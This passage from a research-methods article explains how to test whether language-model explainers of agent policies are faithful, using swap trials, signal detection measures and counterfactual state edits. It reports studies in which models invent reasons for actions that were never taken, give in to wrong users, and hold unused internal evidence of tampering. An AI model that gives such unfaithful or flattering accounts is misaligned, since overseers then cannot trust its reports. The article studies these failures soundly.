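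The test should also use more than one wording. "Why did the agent move left?" assumes the agent had a reason. "Does this move fit the agent's earlier behaviour?" doesn't, but it hints that something may be wrong, so it could also lead to more objections to unaltered moves. Comparing the twins shows whether it does. If the second question leads to more objections to swapped moves but not to unaltered ones, the explainer already had the information it needed to object, and the first wording made it less likely to do so. If objections to both rise equally, the new wording has only made the explainer more likely to object, whether or not the move was swapped.

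Raval and colleagues suggest alternative wordings but tested none of them. One asks the explainer to assess whether the action "is justified by the state". That would suit an operator who wants to catch bad decisions, but it asks whether the action fits the task, not whether it is typical of the agent. On the coin grid, it encourages the explainer to object when B moves right as usual, but not when B moves left towards the coin. Asking the two questions in separate conversations would show whether the explainer can tell them apart.

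They also suggest making the explainer compare the action with the agent's next-best option. Swap trials complicate this, because the best alternative to a foil will often be the action the policy really chose. The prompt would then reveal the real action, and the explainer might object to the foil only because the alternative looked better. To test this wording, an experimenter could name an alternative at random from all the possible actions, though in an environment with only two actions, the alternative to the foil is always the real one.

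The four rows of the table, each combined with three histories and three wordings, give 36 kinds of trial. Presenting each kind in an unaltered, a relabelled and a forced version raises the total to 108. That many trials would exhaust a human participant, but a language model can take each one in a new conversation.

### Coding the explanations

Someone then has to classify each explanation. A single label such as "detected" hides too much, as an experiment on language models' own writing shows. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) tested 19 models by replacing "the" with an unrelated word each time a model wrote it. Depending on the model, between 1% and 46% of answers included a remark that a word was out of place. Fewer than 0.1% of all answers included a statement that a word had been substituted. When models commented, they usually gave an innocent explanation, such as a typo,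 a joke or a mistake in the user's question. One apologised for writing "Rowboat" and said it had meant to write "That's all!"

Under a loose rule, that apology is a detection. Under a strict rule, it is a miss followed by a confabulation. The experiment was far more disruptive than a single false action, since most of the answers became incoherent or repetitive, but the same difficulty would arise with an explainer that calls a left move "surprising" and then says the agent was being cautious. Coders should therefore be able to give an explanation more than one label:

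| Label | Example on the coin grid |
|---|---|
| The record is wrong | "The log says left, but the agent is in cell 4 afterwards." |
| Unusual for this agent | "It has gone right almost every other time." |
| Bad for the task | "This takes it away from the coin." |
| Reason for the move shown | "It went left to get the coin." |
| The policy's real rule | "It usually goes right, wherever the coin is." |
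| Too general to tell | "It is following its strategy." |

The experimenter has to decide which labels count as detection before anyone reads the explanations. "Bad for the task" shouldn't count, just as Wu didn't count criticism of a swapped answer unless the worker also said it was the wrong one. For a relabelled move, the strict standard would require the explainer to say that the record is wrong. For a forced move, the record is accurate, so the right standard is "unusual for this agent". Raval and colleagues wrote a strict and a permissive rule for their sensor test but applied only the strict one. Publishing the counts under both rules would show readers how much the result depends on the choice of rule.

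The coders shouldn't know which trials the experimenter altered or which policy produced them. Removing a trial's label is easy, but the explanation will usually mention the move. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, dealt with this by hiding the moves named in language models' explanations of chess puzzles. A second model, the decoder, then read the position and the edited explanation and guessed the move being explained.

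Asking a model to find the move from an explanation is a useful test of whether the explanation contains anything specific, as long as the controls are in place. In a set of 50 puzzles, one such decoder, Llama 3.3 70B, found the move 68% of the time when the explanation still named it. With the move hidden, it succeeded 7.3% of the time, hardly better than the 4.7% from the position alone, so most of the apparent information had come from the name of the move. With an explanation from a different puzzle, it succeeded 0.7% of the time.

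The choice of decoder also made a large difference. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 38% to 40% of the hidden moves from its own explanations, while the other decoders recovered less than 10%. It may have decoded its own style of explanation better, or guessed the moves it would have played itself. A swap test should therefore use a decoder from a different model family than the explainer.

If a decoder can recover the move from an explanation, Parfenova treats that as an indirect sign that the explanation is faithful. In a swap trial, it would be a sign of the opposite. If the policy picked right and a decoder can easily tell that the explanation is about moving left, the explainer has argued specifically for an action the policy didn't choose. A vague explanation would be harder to decode but less misleading.

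Language models could do some of the coding, with limits. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) includes a piece of chess commentary that reads well but misdescribes the position, and a language model judge gave it nearly perfect scores for relevance and completeness. The paper instead splits the commentary into single claims and checks as many as possible with a chess program. On the coin grid, a short script can check whether the coin is in cell 7 and whether the agent moved towards it, leaving a coder to judge only the stated reason.

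Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TriEx*, also combined a language model judge with a rule-based checker to audit the reasons that language models gave for their poker moves. They found that different judges were most consistent when they categorised or ranked explanations, and unreliable when they gave absolute scores, so labels seem a better choice than marks out of ten. At least two people should also label a sample of the explanations independently, because several language models may agree for the wrong reasons.

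### Detectors that don't use language

An explainer's detection rate is easier to interpret when compared with that of a simple program given the same record. Raval and colleagues propose this comparison for their sensor test but hadn't run it, so they couldn't say whether the explainers had missed something obvious or something too small to detect. On the coin grid, three short programs would cover the main clues. One would check whether the logged move leads to the next cell in the record. Another would flag every move away from the coin, which would show how well an explainer could do with information about the task but none about the policy.

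The remaining program uses the agent's earlier behaviour. It estimates the probability of a move from n earlier moves in similar states, k of which went the same way:

p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate from reaching 0 or 1 when there is little evidence. If the agent has made ten moves with the coin in cell 1, nine right and one left, the estimate for another left move is (1 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 0.17. A program that flags any move with an estimate below 0.2 would flag this one. With no earlier moves, the estimate is 0.5, so the program would not flag the move.

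Someone still has to decide which states are similar. If all the earlier moves had the coin in cell 7, a program that requires the coin to be in the same place has no moves to compare when the coin is in cell 1. A program that ignores the coin would flag the left move. Running both versions shows how well each one detects false moves. If an explainer does no better than these programs, its explanations may still be easier to read, but its language ability hasn't helped it to recognise a false move.

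If the explainer is an open model, the experimenter can also measure how unexpected the move was to it. Cetoli used surprisal, which is −ln p for a word the model gave probability p. After a substitution, surprisal over the next few words rose in all 19 models, including those that almost never commented on the substitution. In the coin test, the experimenter would stop the record just before the move and read the probability the explainer gives to "left". If that is 0.5, the surprisal is about 0.7, and the explainer had no strong expectation. If it is 0.02, the surprisal is about 3.9, and the explainer had enough evidence from the record to expect a different move. If it still gives a confident reason for the left move and doesn't mention that the move was unexpected, missing evidence can't explain the omission.

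## What would a given detection rate show?

An explainer that objects to 80% of the false moves in a test may be worse at recognising them than one that objects to 40%. The detection rate covers only swap trials, so an explainer that objected to 80% of all moves, real or false, would also score 80%. The 13% from the original face experiment is also a detection rate. To interpret a detection rate, an experimenter also needs the false alarm rate, which is how often the explainer objects to real moves, and some idea of how well any explainer could have done with the same records.

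### Hits and false alarms

Psychologists use signal detection theory for this problem. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory*, accuracy depends on both how well an observer can distinguish two situations and how cautiously the observer decides. In a swap test, each record gives the explainer some evidence that the move is false. False moves usually give more evidence than real ones, but the amounts overlap. The explainer objects whenever the evidence passes a threshold called the criterion. Lowering the criterion produces more hits (objections to false moves) but also more false alarms (objections to real ones).

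In the simplest version of the theory, the evidence follows a bell curve for each kind of trial, and both curves have the same width. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is the distance of the criterion from the midpoint between them:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A positive c means that the explainer is reluctant to object. Here are two invented explainers, with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of false moves flagged and the share of real moves accepted:

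| Explainer | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40% | 5% | −0.25 − (−1.64) = 1.39 | 0.95 | 67.5% |
| Suspicious | 80% | 60% | 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59 | −0.55 | 60% |

The suspicious explainer catches twice as many false moves as the cautious one but is much worse at telling them from real ones. With a 60% false-alarm rate, it would need to catch 95% of false moves to match the cautious explainer's d′.

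A single rate can be misleading, as experiments on language models show. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) had simulated users dispute seven models' answers, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. Giving in to a user who was right counted as a hit, and giving in to one who was wrong counted as a false alarm. The researchers then told some models to change an answer only when a fresh check or evidence supported the change. With this instruction, Llama 3.3 70B gave in to 11% of the wrong users who claimed authority, down from 97%, but it also gave in to only 38% of the users who were right, down from 99%. The same instruction made GPT-6 Luna less likely to give in to any user, right or wrong, and didn't improve its d′.

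*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* offers a quick way to read such changes.

This 2026 paper treats a rise in both hits and false alarms as a sign of bias, and a fall in hits with a rise in false alarms as a sign of lost sensitivity. This rule works as a first guess, but it would miss part of the difference between the two invented explainers. If a new wording turned the cautious explainer into the suspicious one, both rates would rise, but d′ would fall by more than half.

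The alteration itself can also shift the criterion. Injected signals, for example, made Hahami and colleagues' model more likely to answer yes to any question. Unaltered trials can't reveal this shift because it occurs only on altered ones. A strange move might also make an explainer more likely to find fault with everything in the record. An experimenter could check for this by asking, on swap trials, about something that is certainly correct, such as the coin's position.

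Rates of 0% and 100% cause a different problem, because z is infinite at both. A common remedy, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the number of objections and 1 to the number of trials. An explainer that catches every swap then gets a z(hits) of 2.14 after 30 trials but 2.94 after 300. The correction can also produce a positive d′ for an explainer that has shown no sensitivity. One that never objects in 30 swap trials and 100 unaltered ones gets a d′ of about 0.44, purely because the numbers of trials differ.

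*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could tell word pairs they had completed themselves from pairs they had been given. Every model's hit rate was close to 100%, so the models' d′ values differed only because of their false alarms. Basta and colleagues declined to interpret d′ for Llama without the extra instruction, because the model gave in at least 96% of the time whether the user was right or wrong. Publishing the raw counts next to d′ lets readers spot such cases.

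### How a random policy limits detection

Even an explainer with perfect knowledge of a policy can't catch every false move if the policy acts partly at random. Suppose that in one state a policy moves right with probability 0.7, stays with probability 0.2 and moves left with probability 0.1. On swap trials, the experimenter replaces the policy's action with one of the other two, chosen with equal probability. The record stops before the next state, so the explainer has only the move itself to judge by.

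On a swap trial, the record shows "right" only if the policy did something else, which happens 30% of the time, and the experimenter then picked right from the two remaining actions. That gives 15%. The same calculation gives the other actions:

| Action in the record | Unaltered trials | Swap trials | Swap ÷ unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 70% | 15% | 0.21 |
| Stay | 20% | 40% | 2 |
| Left | 10% | 45% | 4.5 |

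With equal numbers of swap and unaltered trials, the best detector flags any action that is more common on swap trials, which here means "stay" and "left". It correctly flags 40% + 45% = 85% of swap trials and wrongly flags 20% + 10% = 30% of unaltered ones, for a balanced accuracy of 77.5%. No explainer can beat that, however much it knows about the policy, because a real left move and a false one look identical. Guessing gives 50%, so an explainer that reaches 70% has made most of the possible improvement over chance.

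The maximum detection rate depends on how random the policy is. If the policy always moved right, every false move would be detectable and the maximum would be 100%. If it chose all three actions equally often, real and false moves would have the same frequencies and nobody could do better than 50%.

It also depends on how the experimenter chooses the foil:

| Foil | Best rule | Hits | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
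|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either action not taken, at random | Flag stay and left | 85% | 30% | 77.5% |
| The least likely action not taken | Flag left | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| The most likely action not taken | Flag stay | 70% | 20% | 75% |

The best rules assume that the detector knows how the experimenter picks foils, which an explainer normally doesn't. For example, if the foil is always the most likely alternative, a false record never shows a left move, but an explainer that didn't know this would reasonably find left the most suspicious action. The cap is therefore a high standard, and an explainer that knows the policy can still fall short of it.

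This example also shows a weakness of d′, which changes with the detector's criterion here because three possible actions don't produce two bell curves. With randomly chosen foils, the best detector has a d′ of 1.56. If it became more cautious and flagged only left moves, its d′ would drop to 1.16, even though it had the same information. An experimenter could avoid the criterion by showing the real and false versions of a trial side by side and asking which is false. The best strategy, picking the less likely action, would then be right 80% of the time.

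Longer records help in some tests and hurt in others. The explainer can learn from earlier moves how often the policy takes each action, which brings it closer to the cap without raising the cap. But if the experimenter falsifies several moves, the evidence from them adds up. Suppose the record covers five visits to the same state, and the experimenter has swapped either all five actions or none. Flagging the record when at least three of the five actions are "stay" or "left" gives 97% hits and 16% false alarms, a balanced accuracy of about 90%.

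A single false move is much harder to detect in a long record. The looser version of policy B moves right 90% of the time wherever the coin is. If the record contains one move, flagging every left move catches 90% of swaps and wrongly flags 10% of real moves. If it contains ten moves and the experimenter may have swapped one of them, the record is also likely to contain real left moves, so the best possible balanced accuracy for deciding whether it contains a swap is only about 65%.

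All these caps disappear if the record also includes a next state that contradicts the logged move.

### How much a small test can establish

An explainer that misses every swap in a small test may still catch some in a larger one. The Wilson interval is a standard way of calculating which true rates are compatible with an observed one. When an explainer detects none of n swaps, the upper end of the 95% interval is

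1.96² / (n + 1.96²)

For 30 swaps, that is 3.84 / 33.84, or about 11%. So 0 out of 30 is good evidence against a detection rate of 40%, but it doesn't rule out 10%.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. The 30 explanations in which Raval and colleagues found no warning about false readings came from three explainers, each tested on the same ten consecutive hours. If the explainers tended to fail together, the data might provide little more information than ten independent trials, for which the upper end is 28%, the same as for each explainer separately. Repeating a prompt many times has the same weakness, because it gives a precise estimate for one state but shows little about others.

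To account for repeated questions, Basta and colleagues drew questions at random with replacement, kept all the conversations about each drawn question together, and recalculated their measures. They repeated this 2,000 times. An experimenter could resample states the same way, keeping all versions of a state together, so that the interval reflects how much results vary between states.

Comparing explainers takes more data than testing one. If an explainer catches 8 swaps out of 20, the Wilson interval for its hit rate runs from 22% to 61%. With 40 out of 100, it runs from 31% to 50%. The margin for d′ is wider still because d′ combines two uncertain rates. The cautious explainer's d′ is 0.80 higher than the suspicious one's. With 100 trials of each kind for each explainer, the margin on that gap is about ±0.6, so the experimenter could be fairly confident that the cautious one was better.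 With only 20 of each, the margin would be about ±1.4, and the ranking could easily be wrong.

### When false moves are rare

A test usually contains many swaps, but a real log may contain very few. Suppose an explainer has an 80% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate, and 1 action in 100 is false. Among 10,000 actions, 100 are false, and the explainer flags 80 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 real actions. Only 80 of its 575 flags, or about 14%, are correct.

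In a test where half the actions were false, 94% of the same explainer's objections would be right. An operator who had read only the test results would be surprised by how many of its objections in the real log were false alarms, even though its ability hadn't changed. Its false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8% for half of its objections in the real log to be right.

When swaps are that rare, silence can be the correct response. In the one-move records of the looser policy B, a left move is nine times as likely when the record is false as when it is real. But if only 1 record in 100 is false, then the chance that a given left move is false is

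(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.08

An explainer that aimed to be right as often as possible would accept all of these moves and have a detection rate of zero. The criterion should also depend on the consequences of each kind of error. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* notes that observers can adjust their criterion according to the payoffs for hits and false alarms. If a false command could damage a robot, it may be worth checking a left move that is probably real.

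An explainer that is told how common swaps are may adjust its answers by the wrong amount. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested six open models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a model trained to predict text into an assistant. The models classified German texts as written by a person or an AI, and some prompts stated how common AI texts were. The models adjusted too little for this information before post-training, and most adjusted too much afterwards. An explainer that adjusts too much could fail to object to a swap despite strong evidence of it, if it is told that swaps are rare.

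### What different patterns of detection mean

Which foils an explainer catches often matters more than how many. Take two simple explainers and give each the one-move records of the looser policy B, with the agent in cell 3. One objects to any move away from the coin, and the other objects to any left move:

| Explainer | Coin in cell 7 | Coin in cell 1 | Equal mix of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to moves away from the coin | 90% hits, 10% false alarms | 10% hits, 90% false alarms | 50% hits, 50% false alarms |
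| Objects to left moves | 90% hits, 10% false alarms | 90% hits, 10% false alarms | 90% hits, 10% false alarms |

When the coin is in cell 7, both explainers have a d′ of 2.56, so the test can't distinguish them. When the coin is in cell 1, the explainer that judges by the coin has a d′ of −2.56, because it rejects B's usual moves and accepts the false ones. In the mixed test its d′ is zero, the same as if it were guessing.

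Laubrock points out that bias can't produce a clearly negative d′, because a change of criterion affects both kinds of trial in the same direction, so the evidence must be misleading. In this case, the explainer has applied a sensible idea about the task to a policy that doesn't follow it.

The main patterns support different conclusions:

| What the explainer objects to | What this supports | What remains open |
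|---|---|---|
| Moves that the next state contradicts | It checks the log against the rules of the environment | Whether it knows anything about the policy |
| Foolish moves, including ones typical of the policy | It understands the task | Whether it has learned how this policy behaves |
| Untypical moves, including sensible ones | It has learned this policy's habits | Why the policy has those habits |
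| Almost everything, real or false | It objects readily | Whether it can tell real moves from false ones |
| Almost nothing | It will give a reason for whatever action the record shows | Whether its reasons for real moves are true |

Objections to sensible but untypical foils are good evidence that the explainer knows the policy, but only if it also accepts foolish moves that the policy often makes. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that it objects to most moves.

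The last pattern casts doubt on how an explainer arrives at its reasons, but it doesn't show that all of them are false. Suppose an explainer accounts for policy A's real moves with "It went right to reach the coin" and for every move the experimenter relabels with "It went left to avoid getting stuck." Its detection rate is zero, and it gives reasons for actions the policy never chose. Yet its reason for the real moves is true, because policy A does head for the coin. A stock explanation can be right about every unaltered move if it happens to suit the policy.

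An explainer that doesn't mention a false move may still have been affected by it. Surprisal rose even in those of Cetoli's models that rarely commented on a swapped word. In Laubrock's study, simple classifiers using the models' internal states could separate human from AI texts well, but the models' own answers could not. An explainer may therefore have information that would expose a false move and still write an explanation that doesn't use it. An operator who sees only the explanation can't distinguish this case from one where the explainer lacks the information.

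### Noticing that something is wrong and naming the cause

Models are often better at noticing an anomaly than at explaining it. In *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026) gave models a formal system, such as the lambda calculus (a minimal language for describing computation with functions), and a second version whose rules might be different. The models had to decide whether the rules had changed and, if so, identify which changes explained the differences in behaviour. They often recognised that a system had changed but struggled to say which rules were different. When several changes interacted, they frequently found only some of them. More reasoning helped only modestly, though the researchers call that evidence preliminary.

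This resembles the explainer's task, since the model has to infer a hidden rule from behaviour. But the formal systems had an exact list of rules to recover, while a trained policy may have no rule short enough to state. The gap between noticing and explaining could therefore be even wider for an explainer.

The same gap appears when models look for edits in written reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) told four open models what kind of change had been made to one step of their reasoning, then asked them to find the step. The models located an irrelevant inserted step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, but their success rates for deleted or paraphrased steps were in the low single digits. In separate tests, they detected changes to other models' reasoning about as well as changes to their own. Napa and colleagues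 conclude that the models were responding to general oddness, not to a departure from their own way of reasoning. An explainer that catches only bizarre moves may also be responding to general oddness, because such moves would look odd from almost any agent.

Models that notice an error sometimes invent its cause. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) tested models on an exchange in which a language model had restated a person's commitment and inverted part of it. In 16 of 40 sessions, the model under test said at the first prompt that something had gone wrong, but it did not identify the inversion in any of them. One model pointed to the person's more colloquial language and suggested that the person might have been trained on different text.

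An explainer can "name the cause" by saying either how the false move got into the record, for instance through a logging error, or why the policy normally acts as it does. It can get one right without the other. "The log must be wrong, because this agent always heads for the coin" correctly identifies a relabelled move by policy B but gives the wrong reason for B's behaviour. An experimenter should therefore count how often an explainer that detects a swap also states the policy's real rule. If it detects 80 swaps out of 100 and states the rule in 20 of those 80 cases, the 80% detection rate mostly measures something other than knowledge of the policy's rule.

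Detection isn't sufficient for reporting because it requires only knowing which moves are usual. Suppose the coin is always in cell 7, and a looser version of policy A moves towards it 90% of the time. Its moves then have the same frequencies as the looser policy B's. An explainer that counts moves can flag the unusual left moves of both policies equally well. If it adds that the agent normally goes right to get the coin, it will be correct about A and wrong about B, even though its detection rate is the same for both. A short program could match that rate without giving any reasons.

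Detecting swaps isn't necessary for reporting either. If a policy chooses among its actions with equal probability, "it picks at random" is a complete and accurate account. An explainer that gives this account because it examined the policy's code, and would have given a different one if the code had been different, is reporting. But when the move is the only clue, it can't detect swaps any better than by guessing. The looser policy B is a less extreme case. An explainer that knows B moves right nine times in ten, wherever the coin is, also expects an occasional left. When swaps are rare, it has good reason to accept every left move it sees, including the false ones.

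## Can an explanation be checked by experiments on the policy?

A swap test checks whether an explainer notices a move the policy didn't choose. Anyone with a copy of the policy can also test the stated reason. They use the reason to predict what the policy would do in a state the agent wasn't in. They create that state with a state edit, a change usually made to one feature of the original state. Then they run the policy on the edited state and compare its action with the prediction.

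"It wants the coin" predicts nothing until someone spells out what it rules out. The natural reading is that the agent will move towards the coin wherever it is. Suppose the agent is in cell 3, the coin is yellow and starts in cell 7, and the policy moves right. That explanation and two rivals make these predictions:

| State edit | "It wants the coin" | "It always moves right" | "It heads for the nearest yellow thing" |
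|---|---|---|---|
| Move the coin to cell 5 | Right | Right | Right |
| Move the coin to cell 1 | Left | Right | Left |
| Add a yellow gem in cell 2 | Right | Right | Left |
| Remove the coin | No prediction | Right | No prediction |

Of these edits, only moving the coin to cell 1 can expose policy B, and only adding the gem can expose an agent that chases anything yellow. Removing the coin is less informative than it seems, because we can't infer from an agent's wanting coins what it will do when there are none.

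This grid is small enough to test completely. The agent can be in any of seven cells and the coin in any of the other six, which makes 42 states. "It wants the coin" correctly predicts all 42 of policy A's moves. It also correctly predicts 21 of policy B's, because the coin is to the agent's right in half of the states. A wrong explanation can therefore pass many tests if the experimenter doesn't choose states where a rival explanation predicts a different move.

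If the policy acts partly at random, the experimenter should compare probabilities instead of single moves. Moving the coin from cell 7 to cell 1 lowers the probability of moving right from 0.9 to 0.1 for the partly random version of policy A and leaves it at 0.9 for the partly random version of B. Judging from a single move would lead to the wrong conclusion one time in ten.

Passing such a test shows that an explanation is true of the edited states, but the explainer may still have been right by luck. If the explainer runs the tests itself and drops the claims that fail, its explanation depends on the policy, because the same test on policy B would have led it to drop the claim about the coin.

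### Testing a draft one claim at a time

Kim and colleagues built an explainer that works this way for agents in the game Crafter. In their method, Faithful Agentic XAI (explainable AI), a language model plans what information to gather, calls tools and writes a draft. It then splits the draft into claims small enough to test, such as "The agent chose to make a stone pickaxe because it prioritized gathering iron."

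For each claim, the model notes what evidence it had and looks for an edit whose result could contradict the claim. It might remove the iron from the state and see whether the agent still makes the pickaxe. It can make up to three such tool calls per claim, then marks the claim corroborated, refuted or inconclusive. In its final answer, the model keeps the corroborated claims, drops or rewrites the refuted ones, and leaves out the inconclusive ones or presents them as uncertain.

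The explainer has four tools, but only two can confirm or refute a claim. One changes any of 104 named features of the state and returns the policy's new action. The other searches for a small change that flips the action, and accepts a change only after running the policy on the altered state. The remaining tools estimate how much each feature contributed to the action and summarise the most important moments of the game. The explainer can use these two to form a claim but not to confirm it, because their outputs come from intermediate calculations that may not match what the policy does.

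The researchers trained three policies with different rewards to test the method. Diamond Seeker gets extra reward for progress towards diamonds and Item Hoarder for a large inventory, while Pacifist loses reward for attacking monsters. Each of the 41 scenarios combines a policy, a state and a question. Ten questions ask why the agent did something, eleven ask what it would do if something were different, ten ask when it would take an action such as sleeping, and ten ask about its plans.

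A language model then reads each explanation and writes five predictions, each with a state edit and the action that should follow if the explanation is right. The policy runs on the edited states, and the faithfulness score is the share of correct predictions. The same kind of model also rated fluency from 0 to 1:

| Explainer | Fluency | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Tool outputs shown directly, with no language model | 0.26 | 0.20 |
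| Language model without tools | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Language model that uses the tools as it likes | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Language model that plans, uses the tools and drafts | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| The same, then reflects on the draft | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| The same, then tests the draft's claims | 0.97 | 0.46 |

Giving the model tools made almost no difference by itself. On "why" questions, it scored 0.13 without tools, 0.08 when it chose how to use them, and 0.54 when it had to test its claims. During reflection, the model chose which parts of its draft to keep, revise or remove, without running further tests. This gave it no new information about the policy, so it could only make the draft more plausible by its own judgment.

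Kim and colleagues scored the reflection version in a separate run, so its score of 0.18 should be compared with the 0.40 that claim testing got in that run, rather than with 0.46. Claim testing scored higher than reflection in 34 of the 41 scenarios, and reflection did no better than the unrevised draft.

It is less clear why testing helped. The explainer that tested its claims also ran the policy more often, and Kim and colleagues did not compare it with one that made as many extra runs without aiming them at particular claims. The final answer may also repeat the results of its tests, such as "without iron, it still makes the pickaxe". A model that turns this sentence into a prediction will get it right without learning anything about other states. Elsewhere in the work, they reduced the credit for predictions that copied an edit from the explanation, but they describe no such reduction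 for Crafter.

A score of 0.46 also doesn't mean that 46% of the statements were true. Each explanation faces different tests, and one that makes a few simple claims may get easier ones. The language model that writes the tests can misread the explanation or propose an edit that makes no sense. When a smaller model wrote the tests, the score for claim testing fell to 0.28, still above the other methods' scores of 0.06 to 0.17. Nobody tested whether people could predict the policies' behaviour from the explanations, so we don't know whether the improvement would help a human user. The explainer and the main test writer were also the same model, Qwen3-32B, which is much weaker than current models. A stronger explainer might produce better tests.

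Testing also takes more computation. Each question used about 38,700 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), compared with 14,900 for the version that stopped at the draft.

### Explanations that are right from general knowledge

Kim and colleagues also tried their method on programs that classify people from a table of facts. One predicts diabetes, one credit risk and one whether a defendant will reoffend. In these tests, a prediction counted as correct if the edit moved the program's estimate in the expected direction, so guessing would score about 0.5.

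The language model without tools scored 0.74, the highest of any method and slightly above the 0.70 for claim testing, even though it had never run the programs. Its explanations were based on general knowledge, such as the link between high glucose and diabetes, rather than on the program. They were often still true because a program trained on real patients had learned the same link.

The researchers checked this by removing the most important feature from each program's data (glucose, number of prior crimes or loan size) and retraining the program. The language model still treated these features as important, but the new programs couldn't use them. The language model's score fell on every version, though the paper gives inconsistent figures for the new score. The text gives 0.68 overall and 0.54 on reoffending, while the tables give 0.60 and 0.44, and the three results in the full table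 average 0.63. The score for claim testing barely changed, from 0.70 to 0.71.

Most of the drop came from the reoffending data. On diabetes, the language model's score rose from 0.71 to 0.79 after the researchers removed glucose, though it should have fallen if the model was relying on glucose. Retraining changes a program in other ways too, and Kim and colleagues present the check only as a diagnostic. But the design is useful for policies, because an experimenter can train a second policy that can't use the obvious cause and see whether the explainer still names it.

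### Asking a simulator

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes AXIS, a system that explains the behaviour of simulated cars, which use planning algorithms, not trained policies. To explain a manoeuvre, a language model can use the simulator to add or remove a car, change what a car does, or look up what a car was doing. It gets up to ten rounds and writes a new explanation after each one.

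In one case, a user asks why a car changed lanes. The language model removes another car that had cut in front of it, and the first car stays in its lane. This state edit is good evidence that the other car caused the lane change, provided the simulated driver behaves like the real one. The model also forces the first car to keep its lane, which makes the journey slower and less safe. This second result shows what the lane change achieved, but it explains why the car changed lanes only if we assume that the car chooses well.

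The researchers tried AXIS with five language models in ten traffic scenarios. Another language model, Claude 3.5, compared the explanations with the researchers' own account of what had caused each manoeuvre. Correctness scores were higher with AXIS for all five models, by 0.23 to 0.64 points on a five-point scale. But the researchers took the AXIS scores from the best round of each conversation, chosen partly by its correctness score, while the models without the simulator had only one explanation each. Taking the best of several attempts would raise the score even if the simulator had not helped.

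The judge also used the explanations to predict each car's next action. Its accuracy improved with AXIS for two of the five models and fell for the other three. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that the longer explanations confused the judge.

AXIS did badly when a car behaved irrationally. The language models assumed that every driver followed the rules, so they never ran a simulation in which one didn't. An explainer that assumes agents want coins could fail in the same way on the coin grid. It might move the coin from cell 7 to cells 6, 5 and 4, see the agent go right each time, and count three successful tests.

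*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the Crafter work, uses language models to choose among explanation tools for a policy that controls the water levels in four connected tanks. The system picked the right type of tool for about 97% of 90 sample questions. This figure measures how well the system understood the questions. The researchers judged the faithfulness of its answers only by inspecting examples.

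Its what-if tools all change what the controller does. A user can ask what would happen if a pump ran at a different voltage, if the controller were more cautious, or if a simple on-off switch replaced it. The answers show what other actions would lead to, but not what would have made the policy choose those actions. The system uses a separate tool to estimate the influence of each water level, and reports, for example, that one pump responds mainly to the error in the second tank. One could check this directly by editing the state to change that error and reading the policy's new voltage.

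### Training an explainer and turning text into rules

Developers can train the explainer on the policy's behaviour instead of testing each explanation. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Policy to Language*, gave a language model the situation an agent faced but hid what the agent did. During training, they rewarded the model for writing reasoning that made the agent's decision easier to infer. In the strategy game StarCraft II, GPT-4o inferred the right action from 76.4% of the trained model's explanations, compared with 58.2% of those from a model that had only learned to imitate good examples. When the researchers masked direct mentions of the action, GPT-4o still inferred it from 74.3% of the trained model's explanations.

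Hiding the action prevents one easy form of confabulation, in which the explainer sees a move and then invents a reason for it. The explainer has to learn something about what this policy does. But the reward depends on whether the reader names the right action in the same situation, not on whether the reason would hold in a different one. If the coin is always in cell 7, "The coin is on the right, so it will go right" earns full reward for policy B. Training would reinforce this explanation unless the coin sometimes appeared on the left.

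Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, use the text of an explanation to choose actions in the agent's place. They record 10,000 steps of a trained policy's behaviour, sort each feature into levels such as "low" and "high", and group the states by the action the policy took. A template turns the common conditions into sentences. For a policy that adjusts mobile phone antennas, one sentence begins "I do this action when Interference is below Medium". A language model is used only to translate the user's question into a database query. The researchers also tried having language models write the explanations, but the models left out some of the information.

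Each condition then becomes a rule. If several actions fit the same condition, the rules favour the one the policy took most often. The researchers measure how often the rules match the policy's action in the recorded states, then use the rules to control the agent.

These two tests can give different results. In CartPole, where the agent must balance a pole on a moving cart, the rules matched about 73% of the policy's actions on average but earned only about 17% of the top score, because a few wrong moves are enough to drop the pole. With the antennas, a set of rules that matched 80% of the actions earned a total reward of 10.10, while a simpler set that matched 70% earned 10.88, close to the original policy's 11.08. A good score in the environment therefore doesn't show that an explanation describes the policy.

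Turning a text explanation into rules removes the need to interpret it. "It wants the coin" doesn't specify what the agent does when there are two coins, but a rule must. The rules still come from recorded behaviour, so they have the same gaps as the record. The experimenter would have to compare them with the policy on edited states to find the errors.

### How much an explanation helps a reader predict

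All of these tests ask in some way how well a person or model that has read an explanation can predict what the policy will do in new states. Researchers call this simulatability. A high score can be misleading if the reader would have predicted the behaviour anyway, so Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, compare accuracy with and without the explanation:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

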